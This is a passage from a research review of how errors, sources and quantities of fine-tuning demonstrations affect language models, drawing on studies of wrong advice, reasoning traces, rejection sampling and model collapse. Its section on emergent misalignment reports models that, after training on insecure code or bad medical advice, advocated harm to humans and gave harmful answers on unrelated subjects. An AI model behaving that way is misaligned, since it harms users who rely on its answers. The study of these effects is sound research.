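If SFT trains a model to copy whatever the demonstrations contain, more wrong answers in the dataset should produce a worse model. Several groups have tested this by adding known numbers and kinds of errors to demonstrations, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that training on wrong medical or legal advice made a model's answers much worse, and even hostile on unrelated subjects. Others found that models learned mathematics better from solutions with wrong final answers than from correct solutions written by people. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in which part of the demonstration is wrong.

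### Wrong advice in growing doses

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers about code, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, and the share of wrong answers ranged from 10% to 90% across sets. A judging model then graded the fine-tuned model's answers to about 100 new questions in the same field. The table shows how many answers it graded poor or dangerous when the planted errors were obvious.

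| Wrong share of the training set | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, models fine-tuned on data that was up to 25% incorrect gave hardly more bad answers than GPT-4o did before fine-tuning. The steep losses came between 50% and 75% incorrect data. These results don't support the warning in their abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data is enough to "dramatically degrade" performance.

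This pattern fits the theory because the tests used the model's most likely answer, which can hide minority errors. Even when most of the training answers were wrong, the models usually gave bad answers less often than the training data did, probably because one pass over 6,000 examples didn't fully overwrite what GPT-4o had already learned.

One measure did fall sharply even at a low error rate. The judging model rated 89 of the original GPT-4o's finance answers excellent, but only 16 after fine-tuning on data that was 10% wrong, and 17 when half the data was wrong. Since the larger share of errors made almost no difference, errors can't be the main cause of the drop. The style of the demonstrations is a more likely cause. Testing a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data would settle the question, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't train one. The point they plot as 100% correct is GPT-4o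 without fine-tuning.

They also planted subtle errors, such as the claim that American patents go to the first inventor (they go to the first to file). When half the data contained subtle errors, the judging model rated no answers in finance, health or law as poor or dangerous. Either these errors affected the models less, or the judging model missed some of them.

### Harmful advice that spreads to other subjects

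Faulty demonstrations can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. As Epifano recounts in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code began to advocate harm to humans. Turner and colleagues then got the same effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports.

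Ouyang and colleagues saw the same effect, but only at high error rates. When 90% of the finance data was wrong, the model gave harmful answers to 23% of unrelated questions if the errors were obvious and 39% if they were subtle. For law, the figures were 30% and 47%. When half the data was wrong, the rates were zero. Their coding models gave no harmful answers at any error rate, even though some of the faulty code was insecure, as in the original discovery.

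Epifano tested whether correcting harmful demonstrations works better than deleting them. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary chat answers. Epifano chose some of the bad answers at random and either deleted them or had another model rewrite them correctly. The trained model then answered 56 open questions from Betley and colleagues. The table gives the share of its coherent answers that were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

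| Share of the bad answers changed | Deleted | Rewritten correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the differences at 25% and 50% persisted with three judging models. The order was the same with a second base model, Gemma 4 12B, and with risky financial advice.

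Deletion probably does so little because SFT copies the mix of answers to each kind of question. After deletion, all the remaining medical answers are still bad, whereas rewriting half of them makes half good. Two further tests fit this explanation. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it left the misaligned share at 29.6%. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to new medical questions brought it to 23.1%, between the results for plain deletion and rewriting.

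The mix of medical answers can't explain why answers on other subjects get worse. Epifano cites Wang and colleagues, who found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that forms in pretraining and controls emergent misalignment. If they are right, bad advice mainly strengthens a character the model could already imitate, and good advice on any subject should weaken it. Epifano's results partly support this. After a quarter of the bad answers were deleted, adding model-written answers to questions about bicycles, pets and home repairs reduced the misaligned share to 21.8%. But adding human-written answers to the same questions left it at 26.3%, about the same as deletion alone.

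Further training on correct data also reduced the misalignment. Starting from the misaligned model, 107 steps on corrected answers to the original medical questions cut the misaligned share to 2.4%, compared with 14.9% for the same number of steps on ordinary chat. Correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well, cutting the share to 2.5%.

The damage barely showed on multiple-choice medical exams, where every version scored within one point of the original model, even though the judged quality of their written advice differed by more than fifty points. A repair may also be incomplete. In work by Dubiński and colleagues, which Epifano cites, misalignment seemed to be gone but returned when a prompt resembled the training data. Epifano didn't test for this. Epifano's experiments also changed only a very small set of added weights in one layer, so full fine-tuning might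 behave differently.

Neither study identifies a share of incorrect answers that is generally safe. When half of the answers in the field were correct, GPT-4o showed no emergent misalignment and Qwen showed 14.1%, but the two studies used different data, training methods and ways of sampling answers.

### Solutions that end in a wrong answer

A solution to a mathematics problem can reach a wrong result even when most of its steps are right, whereas in advice the wrong claim is usually the whole answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such solutions are still useful for training. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT write many step-by-step solutions (reasoning traces) and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on traces with right answers, traces with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

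The tests included MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown comes with no human solutions. The scores are percentages, and each is the model's best at any point in training.

| Test | Model | Human solutions | Traces with wrong answers | Traces with right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
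| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Traces with wrong answers beat human solutions for the Gemma and Llama models, but the margins on MATH were small, since two points is ten problems out of 500. Llama's average score over training, rather than its best score, was 15% with the wrong-answer traces and 17% with the human solutions. Fine-tuning on human solutions was also a weak baseline, because Gemma-2-2B and Llama reached the same scores, 17% and 19%, without fine-tuning when the prompt included four worked examples. Qwen, which already scored 53% before training, gained nothing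 from the wrong-answer traces. The advantage on GSM8K was much larger, at 11 and 20 points.

Chandra and colleagues think that human solutions are less effective training data because they differ from what the models would write. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.58 on the wrong-answer traces. To test this explanation, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, the latter's best result with any of the datasets. The wording of the human solutions therefore caused at least part of the problem.

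Bad reasoning lowers accuracy even when its style is familiar to the model, however. Chandra and colleagues also had the larger model write deliberately absurd solutions, such as working out a lemonade recipe by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these with right-answer traces and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on them. Its MATH score fell from 23% with no absurd solutions to 18% when a quarter were absurd, then to 14%, 12% and finally 8% when all of them were. The last score is below the 12% it had before training. The starting loss stayed between 0.55 and 0.59 across the mixes, so the absurd solutions were about as familiar to the model as the right-answer traces.

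Ordinary wrong-answer traces are much better than these. Chandra and colleagues checked ten of them by hand and found that six had only minor problems. Of ten traces with right answers, four had faulty reasoning. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses out of six, if English and at least one of algebra and geometry are compulsory. One trace reached the right answer, 9, by counting the same three choices three times. Another split the problem into the correct three cases but made an arithmetic mistake in two of them and answered 15. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the first trace, even though the second is the better training example.

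Countdown is different because the answer is the calculation itself. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct trace ends with (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A trace that ends with the wrong total doesn't show a successful search, which may be why models trained on traces with right answers scored about twice as high as those trained on traces with wrong answers. Training on wrong answers still raised scores above the models' results with four examples in the prompt (6%, 16% and 9%). Chandra and colleagues had kept only traces that followed the rules of the game, so models could learn those rules even from traces with wrong answers.

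### Filtering traces by their final answers

Two other studies tested whether discarding wrong-answer traces helps models that write long reasoning. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on traces designed to shorten its reasoning. Trained on all 1,000 traces, the model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, two mathematics competitions. Trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers, it scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

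This comparison can't isolate the effect of correctness, because the filtered set was less than half the size and the filter mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. Both versions also scored below the original model's 73.3% on AIME. Each test has only 30 problems, so the AIME difference is two problems. The HMMT score also looks unreliable, because the same method brought Qwen3-4B-Thinking to only 32.7% on that test in the paper's main results, which average 16 answers per problem.

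Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a better-controlled comparison in *Klear-Reasoner*, a report on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. They built balanced training sets from a public collection of mathematics traces and separated easy problems from hard ones. When training on easy problems, removing the wrong traces raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.2% to 45.0%. When training on hard problems, the set that mixed correct and wrong traces did slightly better than the set with only correct ones, scoring 47.3% against 45.6%. The differences on AIME 2025 were less than one point.

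Su and colleagues suggest that wrong traces on hard problems help the model tell valid reasoning from invalid. But SFT doesn't label traces as right or wrong, so it is unclear how the model would learn the difference. A simpler explanation is that even a failed long attempt at a hard problem contains many sound steps. The advantage on hard problems was also only about half a problem out of 30, so it is safer to conclude that filtering didn't help there.

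Su and colleagues kept the incorrect traces when they trained the final model, because 88% of their own data was hard. They were much stricter with their RL data. They removed code problems with fewer than 16 tests. They also removed mathematics problems on which most of a strong model's answers failed the check, because the problem or its answer key was then likely to be faulty.

### Slips and errors that carry forward

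How much harm a wrong step does depends on whether later steps build on it. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) tested this with Pythia-410m, a small open model, and 20,000 written-out calculations per task. Suppose a demonstration adds 47 and 38. The units come to 15, so 1 carries over to the tens. With a local error, the text shows the carried digit as 6, but the next line still uses 1 and the sum is correctly given as 85. With an error that propagates, the next line uses the 6, and everything after it is wrong too.

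The model tolerated many local errors. On addition, it reached perfect accuracy even when random errors affected 70% of the digits in every demonstration, but it failed completely at 90%. Digit frequencies help explain the difference. If each error replaces a digit with a random different one, then at 70% the right digit still appears 30% of the time and each wrong digit only about 8%. At 90%, all ten digits are equally likely, so frequency no longer distinguishes the right one.

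This isn't the full explanation, because models trained on answers without steps lost accuracy steadily as the share of noisy examples grew. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that written steps let the model look back at several earlier lines and rely less on any one of them. They also point out that a model needs far fewer examples to learn a calculation from its steps than from its answer alone.

Errors that carried forward did much more harm. When more than half of the newly computed values were wrong, the model failed on every task. When the task was to find the median of a list, the model could no longer divide by two reliably once the error rate passed 30%. Later lines no longer contain the right value, so the model can't recover it by looking back.

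This distinction explains much of the apparent conflict. In many wrong-answer traces, the error is a late or minor slip, and the other steps are worth learning. In the lemonade solution, an invented formula corrupts every later step. Bad medical advice has no separate steps, so the model learns the false claim itself. Its errors also tend to point the same way, such as telling people they don't need a doctor, so they don't cancel out as random digits do.

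### Correct facts that the model doesn't know

A correct demonstration can still do harm if the model doesn't already know the fact in it. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as who founded a company. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and tested the model on facts that weren't in it, so a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

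The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions was highest, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts. Removing them from the training set then made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had dropped. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship in a formula:

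$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half the facts in the training set are known and half are unknown, accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

The effect was strongest when every training fact was unknown. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On facts that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues think such training teaches a model to produce answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

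Facts that the model always got right weren't the best training data either. Training on them gave 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for facts it sometimes got right.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same pattern in five Llama models. They sorted facts into five levels by how often the model completed them correctly before fine-tuning. The table gives LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy after one pass of fine-tuning on 1,920 facts from a single level. Accuracy is averaged equally over test facts from all five levels.

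| How often the model got the training facts right before | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% of the time | 52.7% |
| 25% to 50% | 57.5% |
| 50% to 75% | 55.2% |
| More than 75% | 53.9% |

At every level, accuracy was highest with 240 facts and fell by up to 14 points when the set grew to 1,920. The decline occurred even with facts that the model knew well, so unfamiliar content can't be the only cause. Ye and colleagues made one pass over each set, so a larger set also brought more updates (30 for 240 facts and 240 for 1,920). The decline may therefore come from the amount of training as much as from the number of facts. In support of this, they found that they could reverse up to 90% of the parameter changes without reducing accuracy, and that doing so sometimes improved it by more than 10 points.

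### Which kind of quality matters for which task

For advice, the claim itself has to be true. The model can still learn the right answers when errors are scattered, but if nearly all the demonstrations in a field are wrong, deleting some of them barely helps, and the developer has to supply correct answers. For factual recall, true demonstrations aren't enough, because the result is limited by what the model learned in pretraining. SFT works best when it draws out facts that the model has already partly learned.

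For long reasoning, sound steps matter most, followed by a style close to the model's own. The final answer is only a rough guide to whether the steps are sound, and it doesn't show whether the style is close. The easiest check is to compare the final answer with a key, so it is most useful for easy problems and for tasks like Countdown, where the answer contains all the work. On hard problems, this check discards many useful solutions and keeps some that reach the right answer by luck.

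## Experiments that vary the number and source of demonstrations

A developer who knows what a sound demonstration looks like must still decide how many to collect and who should write them. Experts are slow and expensive, whereas a model can write as many solutions as the developer's computing budget allows. The evidence suggests that about a thousand examples can teach a model how to answer, but that difficult reasoning keeps improving with far more. Models can write most of these examples, although the result then depends on how their answers are selected.

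### A thousand curated examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no RL. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote 200 of the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers judged the model's answers to 300 prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. The model also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

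Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Their tests on a smaller LLaMA model fit this view. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the answers, as graded by ChatGPT, but filtering 2,000 examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples, which were all single exchanges, raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45% to 76%.

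These grades measure how helpful an answer looks, which may differ from how accurate it is. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this by fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But training on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers made the models worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge.

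| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Over 80,000 varied ChatGPT conversations and answers | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitation models quickly learned its style. With more training data, they used lists in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13% before fine-tuning, and nearly all their answers sounded authoritative. One well-organised answer about a machine-learning algorithm was entirely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that workers who lacked expertise or had little time missed such errors.

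The third row of the table shows that imitation can improve accuracy when the data closely matches the test. Training on a broad sample of conversations did not broadly transfer ChatGPT's abilities. The result also weakens the evidence that more data is useless, because a grader who mainly notices style will see no improvement once the style is right.

### Small and large sets of reasoning traces

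Reasoning tasks have answers that a program can check, so style alone can't raise the score, but small sets at first seemed to be enough here too. *LIMO* (2025) reports an average of 72.8% across its benchmarks after fine-tuning on 817 carefully chosen problems with detailed solutions. The same model scored 49.9% before fine-tuning and 58.3% after fine-tuning on the 114,000 public reasoning traces in OpenThoughts-114k. Muennighoff and colleagues took a similar approach in s1, with about 1,000 hard problems.

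*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four generations of data, each used to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. Results continued to improve as the datasets grew. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
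| 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The method of building the data also changed, so size can't explain all of this. Between the last two rows, the set grew by only a fifth, yet the AIME 2025 score rose by almost 15 points. A cleaner test kept the method fixed and varied the number of examples from 316 to 31,600. Scores rose with size in mathematics and code, and less regularly in science. Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on the LIMO and s1 sets, and their own data gave better results across the scales they tested.

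The strength of the starting model probably explains part of the disagreement. *LIMO* fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 817 examples, and the model may already have had most of the skills those examples drew out. To measure how much earlier training matters, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, pretrained several 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with reasoning data and some without. Doubling the SFT data raised the average score of the model pretrained without reasoning data from 26.6% to 34.0%. The weakest model pretrained with reasoning data scored 37.3% with the normal amount of SFT data.

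*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the newer work and reports many results that favor small demonstration sets. Fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough to bring out reasoning. Yang and colleagues even obtained a substantial improvement from ten examples they had deliberately corrupted. Ten faulty examples can hardly teach mathematics, so the model must have been able to do much of it already. The survey also reports cases in which more SFT data lowered performance.

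A small set of examples can involve many more training updates than its size suggests, because the model may see each example many times. Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 passes over their 1,000 examples, then chose a version of the model from between the fifth and tenth passes. Several studies in the survey found that repeated passes were important for learning to reason.

### Choosing questions, teachers and answers

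Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes one set of traces better than another of the same size. For each comparison, they usually built sets of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same model on each set, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

The choice of questions mattered a great deal. The best source of programming questions gave an average of 38.8% and the worst 21.6%, although DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers. The two best sources together gave 41.3%, but the best sixteen gave 36.4%. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' preference for varied prompts, but they wanted to build a general assistant, whereas the OpenThoughts tests cover three subjects, so a wider mix may have contained more weak material.

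A model that scores higher on benchmarks can be a worse teacher. DeepSeek-R1 outscored QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But when both models answered the same mathematics questions, the student trained on QwQ-32B's answers scored 71.6% on the mathematics tests, while the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's scored 64.8%. A student trained on answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored only 49.0%. Guha and colleagues didn't establish why. One possible reason is that direct, deductive traces can be easier to learn from than traces that explore many branches, as a study in the survey by Yu and colleagues found.

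Developers can also get more data by asking the teacher each question several times. In the science experiments, Guha and colleagues removed duplicate questions and compared one, four and sixteen answers per question, keeping the total at 31,600 examples. The overall average scores were 35.0%, 35.8% and 36.2%. These differences are small, but the results show that a developer can use a sixteenth as many questions without lowering the average score. The final set of 1.2 million examples used sixteen answers per question, so it needed about 75,000 questions.

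Removing wrong answers, however, brought no clear benefit. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and compared several ways of choosing half of them. Training on a random half gave 64.8% on the mathematics tests, training on a half verified by a GPT model gave 61.4%, and training on all 63,200 gave 65.6%. In code and science, too, no filter clearly beat keeping every answer. As the experiments with wrong traces showed, failed attempts at hard problems can contain many useful steps, and a filter tends to discard these attempts first.

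### Long and short traces

Akter and colleagues used answer length as a rough sign of detailed reasoning. They fine-tuned one of their models on a large mixed collection, and again on only the examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words).

| SFT data | Mathematics | Science | Code | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed collection | 28.4% | 35.2% | 10.2% | 57.6% |
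| Twice as much of it | 23.5% | 39.7% | 11.8% | 57.1% |
| Only long answers | 61.0% | 47.3% | 22.5% | 39.9% |

Training on the long examples more than doubled the number of correct mathematics answers, whereas doubling the mixed data reduced mathematics accuracy. Akter and colleagues conclude that data quality matters most in SFT. However, their alternative "small, high-quality" set was the OpenThoughts collection of 1.2 million examples, which is small only in relative terms. The fall in instruction-following also shows that the best data for one ability can be poor for another.

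Length itself may not be the cause, because long answers tend to address harder problems and come from stronger teachers, and each one contains more tokens to learn from. Yu and colleagues make the same objection to much of the literature on trace length. They also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as traces grew longer. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

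### How a checker turns samples into demonstrations

OpenThoughts depended on strong teachers. When no stronger model is available, a developer can fine-tune a model on its own answers if there is a way to separate the good ones from the bad. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) used rejection sampling to filter solutions. They had one model write step-by-step solutions, kept those whose final answers matched the key, and fine-tuned another model on them.

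Ho and colleagues used a large version of GPT-3 as the teacher and smaller versions as students. On one set of arithmetic problems, training on one solution per problem raised a student's score from 5% to 33%. When the teacher made 64 attempts at each problem, the student reached 53%. On questions about dates, a student outscored its teacher, 84% to 74%. This is possible because the filter removes many of the teacher's mistakes from the student's training data.

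In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), the teacher and the student are the same model. The model attempts the problems, trains on its successful solutions, and repeats. When it fails a problem, it receives the right answer and generates reasoning that leads to it. ReST-EM, a method from Google DeepMind, also alternates between sampling and fine-tuning, with many samples per problem. Both methods still need people to supply the questions and a way to check the answers, but not to write solutions.

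How good the resulting data is depends on the checker and on the model that writes the answers. Let $a$ be the share of samples that are right, $t$ the share of right samples that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong samples that it accepts. The share of right answers in the filtered data is then

$$s = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

The table works this out for 1,000 samples.

| Samples that are right | Checker accepts, of right / of wrong | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
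| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 90% / 10% | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| 40% | 90% / 10% | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| 10% | 90% / 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10% | 90% / 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 40% | 90% / 20% | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| 40% | 45% / 5% | 180 | 30 | 86% |

With the same checker, the data is almost clean when the model is usually right, but half of it is wrong when the model is right only one time in ten. The last row has the same share of right answers as the second because $s$ depends on the ratio of $f$ to $t$. A checker that rejects half the right answers can therefore still produce good data if it is also strict with wrong answers, but the developer has to generate more samples.

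Most collections mix easy and hard problems, and filtering changes the mix. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at problems it gets right 80% of the time and 1,000 at problems it gets right 10% of the time. The first checker keeps 740 of the easy attempts and 180 of the hard ones. Hard problems fall from half of the data to about 20%, but they account for 90 of the 110 wrong answers that remain. Developers can restore the balance by sampling hard problems more often, although this raises the overall share of errors.

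These figures may also explain why filtering helped OpenThoughts so little. Most of a strong teacher's answers are already right, so a filter has few errors to remove and can easily do more harm than good by discarding hard problems. A weak model has much more to gain from a checker because more of its answers are wrong.

A matching final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Ho and colleagues found faulty reasoning in 27.6% of the solutions to date problems that had passed their filter, though their tests suggested these solutions could still help the student. Do and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, got better results by also selecting for solutions in which each step was relevant and followed from the one before.

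### Model collapse

If each model learns from the unselected output of the one before it, rare answers can gradually disappear. Suppose a model gives a certain unusual answer 1% of the time, and its successor learns from 100 of its samples. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the answer. The successor then has no example to learn from, and the answer won't appear in the training data for later models either. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that repeated training on unfiltered output shifted what models produced and made it less varied, an effect known as model collapse.

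Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, replied that selection can prevent this. They trained a small model on 200,000 correct examples to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. Its answers fell within 1% of the true values 20.2% of the time. When it wrote 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was that accurate 60.4% of the time, but the model was poor at picking it out. The candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

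They then trained new models on up to 10 million of its answers. Without a checker, even 10 million examples produced a model worse than the original. When a perfect checker selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. Feng and colleagues also tested checkers that let some wrong answers through at random. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the original once the checker let through no more than about 54% of the wrong answers. According to the formula above, only about 32% of the training answers were right at that point. The checker didn't need to be accurate because its errors were random and the new model saw so many examples.

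Their theory explains this tolerance for a simpler task in which every question has two possible answers. With unlimited data, the trained model becomes perfect if the share of wrong samples is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + f/t}$$

and always wrong if the share is above it. For a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, $p_\star$ is 90%. This is the third row of the table, where right and wrong answers are equally common in the filtered data. Below that point, right answers form the majority and the model can learn from them. As with scattered errors in human demonstrations, this works only if the errors don't follow a pattern that the model can learn.

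The second experiment shows that choosing a checker can be difficult. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news summaries and had it summarise all the articles. They then selected some of these summaries for further training. When they chose the eighth that shared the most words with the human-written summaries, the new model did better than one trained on the entire human-written collection. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select summaries worked no better than choosing at random. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 itself assigned the highest probability worked better. The word-overlap method relied on a human summary of every article, so its success doesn't show that developers can do without human work.

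### What repeated filtering converges to

Feng and colleagues filtered once. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied repeated filtering in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, using linear regression with an imperfect verifier. The verifier accepts a data point if it is close enough to what its own estimate predicts. In their analysis, each round moves the model's estimate closer to the verifier's, and eventually converges to it if the number of samples grows from round to round. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

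For example, suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 10.5 and the model starts at 9.7. If each round halves the distance to the verifier's estimate, the model moves to 10.1, 10.3 and 10.4. Its error falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in the first round, then rises to 0.3 and 0.4 and approaches 0.5. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that the method worked.

Yi and colleagues found similar patterns in neural networks. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its output that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved quickly and then levelled off. Its final distance from real images was 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving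 early or got worse. The verifier also rejected too many hard-to-draw digits, which limited the variety of the output.

Yi and colleagues also retrained a small language model on news summaries for 15 rounds, keeping the summaries closest to human-written ones. The model's score rose and then stabilised. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value, so collapse isn't inevitable within a few rounds. Other studies they cite limited the damage by mixing in real data or by keeping data from earlier rounds.

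Repeated filtering can remove the errors that a checker usually catches, but not the ones it misses. Suppose a test suite for programs never tries negative numbers. At first, 40% of a model's programs are right, 10% fail only on negative numbers, and 50% are wrong in other ways. The suite accepts 90% of the first two kinds (it sometimes stops slow programs) and 10% of the third. If the model copies the accepted programs exactly, its output changes as follows:

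| Round | Right | Fail on negative numbers | Other errors | Accepted by the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 18% | 10% | 82% |
| 2 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 89% |
| Limit | 80% | 20% | 0% | 90% |

Programs that fail on negative numbers become twice as common because the tests filter out other programs. More samples or more rounds can't bring the model above 80%, but adding one test with a negative number could. The developer is still doing SFT on demonstrations, but the easiest way to improve those demonstrations is to improve the evaluator.

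## Measurements of how often human and automatic evaluators are wrong

Before any model trains on their verdicts, researchers have measured how often human annotators, answer checkers, test suites and judging models are wrong. Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, judging models tend to err by accepting wrong ones, and test suites do both.

### How often annotators agree

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked hired annotators to pick the best of four texts. Later projects used pairs of answers, which annotators either compared directly or ranked as part of a longer list, so guessing would produce 50% agreement instead of 25%. The table shows the 2019 results alongside those of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the InstructGPT paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human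 feedback* (2022), and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with one another | 4 | about 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive texts | Researchers with annotators | 4 | 38% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Researchers with annotators | 4 | 46% |
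| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 2 | 73% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with annotators | 2 | 77% |
| InstructGPT | Annotators who labelled the training data | 2 | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Other annotators | 2 | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | about 63% |

Screening and expertise don't explain much of the variation in agreement. InstructGPT's second group of annotators did not take the screening test that the first group passed, yet they agreed with each other more often than the first group did. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the annotators.

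Anthropic selected its workers for the quality of their writing and didn't filter them by agreement. It told them to reward only helpful and honest answers, but didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing broken web links.

### From agreement to accuracy

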